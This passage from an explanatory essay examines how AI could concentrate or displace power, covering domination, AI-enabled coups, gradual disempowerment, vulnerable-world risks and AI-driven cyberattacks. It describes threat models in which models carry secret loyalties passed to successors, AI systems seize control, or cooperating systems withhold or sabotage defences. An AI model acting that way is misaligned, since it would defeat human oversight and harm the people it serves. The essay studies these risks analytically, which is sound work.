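Republican theorists reply that it matters how people make interference unlikely. For centuries, writers produced books of advice meant to make princes better people. Subjects could instead set up courts and parliaments that limited what any prince could do. Both might reduce the probability of interference by the same amount, but only the courts and parliaments make the prince less of a master. Training an AI system to be kind is like giving the prince a book of advice, while keeping the ability to switch it off is like setting up a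 parliament.

Both sides have reason to want an off switch for most AI systems. Nobody can yet measure a system's motives well enough to rely on them alone, and the switch makes harm less likely if those motives turn out to be worse than they looked. The two sides disagree about whether people should give up the power to overrule a system with a long and excellent record if doing so could save many more lives.

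Critics also object that Pettit's definition of domination is too broad. It would count a strong man as dominating most of the people he passes in the street, because he could beat them up, and a carer as dominating a patient, because the carer could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. That is awkward too, because a wife who avoids her husband's violence by constantly flattering him would not count as dominated. A better answer may be that the law constrains the strong man and the carer, who would both risk prison, but would not similarly constrain a superintelligence that no court could punish.

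Republican ideas also apply to much weaker systems. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten freedom because they can influence what people think without their knowledge, and give them little power in return. This seems milder than Sparrow's case because people can close an account, though leaving is harder for someone whose friends or customers are all on the same site.

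### Three ways for people to lose power

Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over people, and focuses on cases where an AI system actually uses that power. He distinguishes it from incapacitation, which is losing the ability to build a good life, and from disenfranchisement, which is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Suppose an AI system controls the river that a farming valley depends on. It dominates the farmers if it threatens to cut off the water unless they work for it. If it instead diverts the river to cool its computers and asks nothing of the farmers, it incapacitates them, because they can no longer grow food. In a third case, the river keeps flowing and the farmers live comfortably, but AI systems decide what the rest of the world builds, studies and teaches for the next thousand years. The farmers, like everyone else, have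 then lost their say in the future.

The case is less clear if the system pays the farmers good wages because it needs their labour. Bales describes one view on which power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. The farmers are dominated on this view, because the system pays them well for its own purposes. On another view, they are not dominated, because they do in fact benefit. Bales prefers the first view, but adds that the benefits may be worth the harm of domination.

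The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the most extreme form of incapacitation when he remarks that people are made of atoms an AI system "can use for something else". Bales notes that only a system with nearly limitless goals would go that far.

People could be disenfranchised while still able to defend themselves. In Bales's scenario of AI systems spreading across the galaxy, people might keep the Earth only because their weapons deterred an attack. But even if disenfranchisement didn't kill people, it may put them in more danger than before. Today, people who care whether humanity survives make many important decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

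### When rulers no longer need people

People can live under an AI system's power even if the system isn't their master. In a thought experiment by Gwilym David Blunt, a legislator programs machines to enforce his laws against one group in the name of another, and then dies. The machines aren't sophisticated enough to be agents, and nobody can reprogram them. Blunt thinks this would be domination by the system itself, but he doesn't expect anything like it soon. As long as somebody can give the machines new orders, that person has the power.

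Until now, anyone seeking great power has needed the help of many other people. 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. This dependence limits their power because workers can strike, officials can leak documents, and soldiers can refuse to fire. Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy people do more work and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue and machines did most of the work, governments would lose much of this incentive, and a general strike would have little effect.

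Suppose each participant in an illegal plot independently has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that requires 50 people has about a 0.5 percent chance of staying secret (0.9^50), while one that requires three has about a 73 percent chance. Real plotters influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but replacing 47 people with obedient software would still remove most of the risk of exposure.

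Earlier machines also shifted power, and not always towards those who already had it. The printing press helped move it from the church to city merchants. If competition keeps good AI systems cheap, they could help a small charity investigate a government ministry. But the press replaced only scribes, while AI could replace many kinds of workers at once, including those whose cooperation a ruler now needs.

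### Coups with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most sudden version of this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They worried about AI systems being loyal to an institution's leaders instead of the law, AI systems having secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the best systems.

80,000 Hours describes several ways an automated military coup could happen. An army might train its AI systems to obey the head of state, who could then order them to arrest the parliament. An AI company's leaders might secretly make a model loyal to themselves. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until armies and ministries were using systems that shared it. A group with a large lead in hacking could instead take over another country's military systems or disable them. A coup might not require a large force, since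 a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

Several things make such a coup less likely. Successful coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies have good reason to test any weapon that could turn on its owners. Would-be plotters may also distrust their own AI systems. A group that seized one government would still be far from controlling the world, because no single institution makes all the important decisions.

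These points are weaker when countries are competing. A government that fears falling behind an enemy may deploy military systems before testing them properly, and even careful tests might miss a hidden loyalty. Coups are also rare in democracies partly because plotters have so far needed human soldiers to cooperate.

Automation could make coups harder. An AI soldier trained to refuse illegal orders would not give in to bribes or threats to family, as a human soldier might. This safeguard would depend on who trained the AI and who could check the training. If government inspectors did the checking, company leaders would find it harder to seize power, but officials might find it easier. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests sharing access to the strongest systems among several parties, such as legislators and independent auditors.

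### Large AI workforces and slow institutions

A small group could also gain power without breaking the law. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The American government puts all AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its computer systems. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers.

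When the president proposes to block one of Apex's mergers, the council's models forecast economic collapse. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, but these are mostly weaker versions of the two merging companies' models. They defend the merger persuasively, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex and its partner could take over openly but don't need to.

The story is deliberately stylised, and its events aren't predictions. It shows how a gap in capability can be self-perpetuating, because the people who would want to oppose Apex can't tell what is happening without help from systems that Apex built.

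Elections and courts may also be too slow. If capability kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have recently done, it would double about 13 times in a four-year presidential term, a roughly 10,000-fold increase. During a two-year lawsuit, it would grow about 100-fold. Voters would be judging decisions about systems that had long since been replaced. However, time horizons don't measure political change, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Judges can sometimes order a company to stop within days, and parliaments have passed emergency laws overnight, but both need to know that there is an emergency.

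80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay spread out without special effort. Improvements in AI might slow before anyone gains a decisive lead, and regulators might distribute the gains widely. Most powerful people today would also lose out if a few others took control, so they have reason to resist, though they would need to notice in time and agree on what to do.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if no one stages a coup and no AI system tries to take over. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, writers need readers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems replace people in these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens.

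Each step may look sensible. A company that replaces its managers with AI beats one that doesn't, so its rivals follow. AI firms then pay a growing share of taxes, and ministers listen to them more. AI systems write more of what people read, including articles about whether society should rely on AI this much. People who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep it in others. For example, people with less money have less say in politics, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

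The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). They could keep the right to vote but no longer understand what they were voting on.

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry, that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. He thinks people who expect this have misjudged how fast it would happen. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that someone who heard about today's AI systems five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment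 than there has been. He published the lecture the following month as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

This is good evidence that institutions adapt more slowly than capabilities grow, which gives people time. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI systems could run whole companies, as Ball concedes. He says that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, societies may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism.

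Another objection is that people own the companies and elect the governments, and need not give up their ownership or their votes. If AI systems did what they were told, voters could have their governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that ownership and voting rights depend on institutions that could weaken along with people's other sources of influence. People therefore have the best chance of securing a share of the profits while their work and cooperation still matter.

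### Rule by an AI or by people with AI

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a human would be worse than one by an AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for honesty and kindness, and can watch them much more closely than society can watch a person. Davidson also expects that people willing to seize absolute power would be unusually ruthless, and that humans are more likely than AI systems to be sadistic or vengeful. An AI system able to take over would also be very competent, so it might avoid disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could do the same by taking an AI system's advice.

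The strongest evidence that an AI usurper would have worse values than a human one is the takeover itself, which would show that the system's training had gone badly wrong. Suppose three-quarters of possible AI systems score 80 for their values and the rest score 0, while three-quarters of people score 55 and the rest score 35. The average AI system then scores 60 and the average person scores 50. But if only the worst quarter of each group would seize power, an AI usurper scores 0 and a human usurper scores 35.

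Davidson accepts the logic but doubts that it applies so strongly. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on its willingness to respect laws and other people's rights than on what it ultimately wants. Developers might fail to teach a system restraint but still give it fairly good goals. He is less optimistic about systems that learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, because their training could favour speed and efficiency over kindness. A world run by systems with those priorities might contain little that people value.

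A human ruler would at least be likely to value familiar things such as friendship and pleasure. With total security and unlimited wealth, the ruler would also have less reason to silence or torture opponents. Against this, 80,000 Hours points to small groups that have held unchecked power, such as the Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI systems could also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator dies.

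Some people see advantages in concentrating power, because a single developer with no competitors would have no reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to dangerous weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks without a dictator, and that the struggle to become the single developer could be very dangerous.

Davidson's comparison relies heavily on how pleasant AI models are today, which is weak evidence about how a system would behave once it had broken free of its developers. There is much more evidence about how human dictators treat people, and most of it is unfavorable. Both would dominate everyone else in Pettit's sense, so the comparison is only about how well they would treat people. It may not be necessary to choose which to guard against, because some precautions work against both. For example, an audit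 that looks for hidden goals in a model could find them whether a person put them there or they arose by accident.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry think that handing power to AI would be acceptable, or at least better than the alternatives. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who could see no future except rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer it, but he thought it much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

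Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that if AI could clearly cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical.

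Mills linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from humans. Mills also reported that Amodei had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

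Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has a more mixed view of letting it complete particular tasks. He thinks it is often desirable for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug with little human involvement, because this could save many lives. He also said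 it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including developing stronger AI systems without enough supervision.

He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic, though Castro notes that he cited essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight.

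Amodei's denial is consistent with the remark about life-critical cases if handing over a task differs from handing over government. Pettit's example of the drinks cupboard suggests a possible difference. A hospital that lets an AI system run its intensive care unit, but could take the job back tomorrow, is in Andrea's position. If after ten years none of its doctors could do the work, the hospital would still have the right to take the job back but couldn't do so without endangering patients. Many such decisions, each reasonable, could leave a society dependent on AI even though no one chose to let AI govern. Amodei's rivals face this problem as much as he does because they are automating the same kinds of work.

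Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) sets out the details in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

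OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would track a model's capability, so a limit relative to people would also require a way to measure what people can do. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't. In Lovett's terms, the proposal would reduce the imbalance of power but leave open who would constrain the companies that hold that power.

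## Risks that depend on the level of capability

OpenAI's proposed limit is on capability relative to people, so it addresses a gap in capability. Some dangers can exist without a gap. If everyone could make a bomb that destroyed a city, everyone would be in danger even though nobody had a lead over anybody else.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

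In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could have been made from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's scenario, to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Eventually any inventive science student could have built a bomb.

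Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

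Suppose that each person who has such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it in a given year, independently of the others. If N people have it and defences stop a fraction d of attempts, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001 × (1 − d))^N

| People who have the weapon | No defence | Defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
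| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Nearly 100% | 63% |

In this formula, the danger depends on how many people are capable enough to do the damage, not on how one person's capability compares with another's. A hundredfold increase in their number cancels out a defence that stops 99 percent of attempts.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. But if the same effort could produce a germ that killed billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilization.

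Two equally strong powers can also be a danger to everyone. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Bostrom imagines a technology that made submarines easy to track. Each side might then have attacked for fear that the other would, as in Fearon's first-strike problem, and the war could have destroyed civilisation.

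Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to dangers like easily made nuclear weapons, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent them. The history of nuclear weapons gives this doubt some support, since more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had them and no private group is believed ever to have had one. But this depended on the materials being hard to make, which Bostrom regards as luck.

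### When equal capability protects people

Equal capability protects people only if defence is not much harder than attack. The ratio form of the contest success function, with m = 1, can take this into account:

p = a / (a + r × b)

Here p is the chance that an attack succeeds, a is the attacker's strength, and b is the defender's strength. The balance between offence and defence, r, is the value of a unit of the defender's strength relative to a unit of the attacker's.

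| Balance | Attacker 10 times as strong | Equal strength | Defender 10 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours attack (r = 0.01) | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| Even (r = 1) | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Favours defence (r = 100) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Closing the capability gap between attacker and defender hardly helps when attack has the advantage, because even a much stronger defender usually loses. When defence has the advantage, a defender with a tenth of the attacker's strength still stops most attacks, though an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed.

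The balance can change as technology improves. Bostrom says a vulnerability ends when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. That may never be possible for nuclear weapons, in which case the world would have been permanently vulnerable if they had been easy to make.

In hacking, the same AI model can help an attacker more than a defender. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it has succeeded, because the malware it planted makes contact. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the company it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and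 take responsibility for it, and that automated defence cannot yet be relied on.

This disadvantage may be temporary. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, there were similar worries in the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit became widely available. Attackers used these tools, but defenders also used them to test their own systems. According to the same commentary, the most disruptive effects often come before defenders have adapted.

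### The attacks of autumn 2026

A recent wave of hacking provides some evidence. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally designed to test defences, direct AI agents to break into computer systems.

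*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen the rise since September. The agency said the attacks cost little largely because these frameworks are widely available, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to companies' models without permission. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

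According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker would lack without them. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC also said established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

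Part of the risk depends on the level of capability rather than the gap between models. The open models the attackers used were months behind those of the leading AI companies, but they were capable enough for the attacks. A larger or smaller lead for Anthropic or OpenAI over the open models would not have made a company with an old password exposed online any safer.

Gaps in capability also matter, but they need to be measured between each attacker and each victim. The same agent might break into one hospital and fail at another that keeps its software up to date and deletes old accounts. The second hospital's defences are strong enough to stop this particular attack without a better AI model than the attacker's, or any AI at all. A national average of the gap between attackers and defenders would not show this difference.

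The NCSC's evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Today's frameworks are easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier, so the attacks it misses may also be the ones that good practice is worst at stopping. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical flaws that people in the field called "Black October". Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, and expects the rise in flaws to take a long time to level off.

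Good practice may also have to become more demanding as models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test contained no planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", and now advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. An organisation that takes a month to install patches may have followed good practice in 2024 but now fall below the standard it needs.

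### Why level and gap are hard to separate

Unaided human ability changes slowly, so when AI's level rises, its gap over unaided people rises by almost the same amount. Suppose AI's skill at finding software flaws goes from 50 to 80 on some scale in a year, while unaided people stay at 40. The level and the gap both rise by 30. If hacking increases over the same year, the higher level and the wider gap would explain the increase equally well.

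The attackers' level can rise while their lead over defenders shrinks if the defenders have AI as well. If AI tools had raised the defenders from 40 to 75 in that year, the gap would have shrunk from 10 to 5 even though the attackers' level rose by 30. An increase in successful attacks would then suggest that the level mattered more, or that the balance favours attack so strongly that narrowing the gap didn't help.

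The autumn attacks look a little like this test, because attacks increased even though defenders could buy better models than the open ones many attackers used. But if Chismon is right, defenders couldn't use those models as freely, so attackers may have been able to do more even with weaker models.

Predictions of AI takeover also depend on how capable everyone else becomes. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the well-known scenario *AI 2027* on this point. He argues that its leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. If the same progress gave ordinary people better medicine, software and protective equipment, the leading AI could become as capable as the scenario describes without its lead growing as much.

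One reply is that in the scenario the defences would also come from AI, and the most capable AI systems are working together. These systems could withhold a defence that threatened their plans, or supply a faulty version, so giving defenders AI narrows the gap in capability only if that AI is working for them.

### Four cases

The main danger depends on both the level of capability and the gap. In the table, the level is what the strongest agent can do, and the gap is how far that agent is ahead of everyone else.

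| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low level | Local violence and accidents | Conquest or domination of a weaker group |
| High level | Devastation by anyone willing to cause it | Permanent control by one agent, or one agent's mistake |

Two neighbouring villages armed with spears both have a low level of capability, and the gap in capability between them is small. They can do each other terrible harm, but people elsewhere will hardly notice, and the survivors can usually rebuild.

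European expansion shows what a large gap in capability can do even when the level of capability is fairly low. Bostrom remarks that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and project force could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not made these inventions and could not match them. The expansion was a catastrophe for the societies it reached, but sixteenth-century ships and guns could not have destroyed humanity. This is the best example for the view that gaps matter, since history would probably have been very different if both sides had had the same ships.

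If nuclear weapons were easy to make, people would have a high level of capability with only small gaps between them. This equality would not protect them, because the danger comes from the few people who would use the weapon and cannot be deterred. The Cold War was a milder version of this situation, in which two sides, rather than millions of people, held nuclear weapons.

When the level of capability is high and the gap between agents is large, one agent might take control and keep it. It could also destroy a great deal by accident. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A well-meaning superintelligence, or a company that controlled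 one, could make a much larger error that nobody could stop.

Many disagreements about AI policy arise because people worry about risks in different cells of this table. Publishing a powerful model reduces the danger of control by one agent but increases the danger from everyone else, and keeping it private does the reverse.

### Spreading capability

Suppose a single company has a dangerous ability and a 1 percent chance each year of misusing it disastrously. By the earlier calculation, the risk is the same if 10,000 people have the ability, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it, and there are no defences. If defences stop 99 percent of attempts, it takes a million people to reach the same risk. Whether spreading the ability makes the world safer therefore depends on how far people can trust the single holder and how good their defences are. The harm may also last longer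 with a single holder, because a city can recover from an attack but might never regain its freedom if nobody can remove the holder.

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and close an account. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. But the illegal resellers show that people can also get around a company's control over access.

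Wider access helps defenders as well as attackers. In its assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC expects capable open-source models to make it easier to build tools for both. But Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Computer Weekly that the most worrying part is how accessible powerful hacking abilities are becoming to new actors.

### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants to shift the balance toward defense instead of choosing between one holder of power and millions. He calls his approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing technology quickly, prioritizing technology that protects people, and avoiding protection that requires giving more power to a central authority.

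He argues for the three parts by imagining what happens without each one. Without the emphasis on defence, the world faces a constant risk that catastrophe will strike, or that someone will offer protection and then rule permanently. Without decentralisation, the authority meant to protect people can itself be the danger. His examples are government-funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

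Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, many buildings already filter their air, and instructions for making a vaccine are public. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. On average, each infected person infects fewer than one other, so the outbreak dies out without anyone having to control the population. None of this depends on knowing who released the virus, or on what he calls "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge.

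He considers short timelines the most compelling objection. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to install air filters everywhere and secure the world's software. In that case, he suggests making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give these owners a financial reason to secure their equipment.

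If that were not enough, Buterin would favour being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army, which he thinks is the most likely source of a disaster. He regards such measures as temporary, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

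Buterin has since become less hopeful about slowing AI down. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that by November he saw no prospect of a slowdown and feared that safety would come to mean domination by a few. In December he criticised a plan, discussed by the writer Scott Alexander, in which a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that he prefers open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

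The main weakness in his case is that an adequate defence may not exist. Air filters and software patches do nothing against a nuclear explosion, and a future weapon might be more like a bomb than a virus. Chismon's account of hacking suggests that defence can also be slow for organisational reasons, even when people know what to do.

### The case for restricting access

Bostrom proposes reducing some biological dangers by limiting who has the equipment. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, so that the machines that make it would not be sold to just anyone. Researchers would still get the DNA they needed, and the companies could refuse an order for a deadly virus. AI companies could similarly sell access to a dangerous ability without publishing the model that has it.

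Restriction can delay the spread of a capability even when it doesn't last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, with help from spies, and would have needed only another year or two without them. For AI, a delay would give defenders more of the preparation time that the AI Security Institute describes.

But Bostrom thinks full protection against every possible black ball would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. Whoever ran that system would have enormous power over everyone else, so this remedy for the risks of a high level of capability would create a very large gap in capability. He describes more targeted limits as partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

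Restricting access to powerful models can also hinder people who defend against attacks. *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще* (Antipov, 2026) reports that open-source developers, including people who work on Bitcoin, asked AI companies in August for early access to powerful models to protect their software from attack. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have to wait for permission, even though criminals can buy access from illegal resellers. Giving defenders a model some months before anyone else partly addresses this complaint, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

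Early access is most useful when a defence is easy to copy. Once a developer has fixed a software flaw, everyone who uses the program can install the patch with little effort. A vaccine is harder to distribute, because people have to manufacture it and give it to each patient while the virus spreads by itself. The argument for sharing AI widely is therefore stronger for AI that finds software flaws than for AI that designs viruses. But a general-purpose model may be able to do both, and once its weights are public, its developer cannot reliably let people use one ability without the other.
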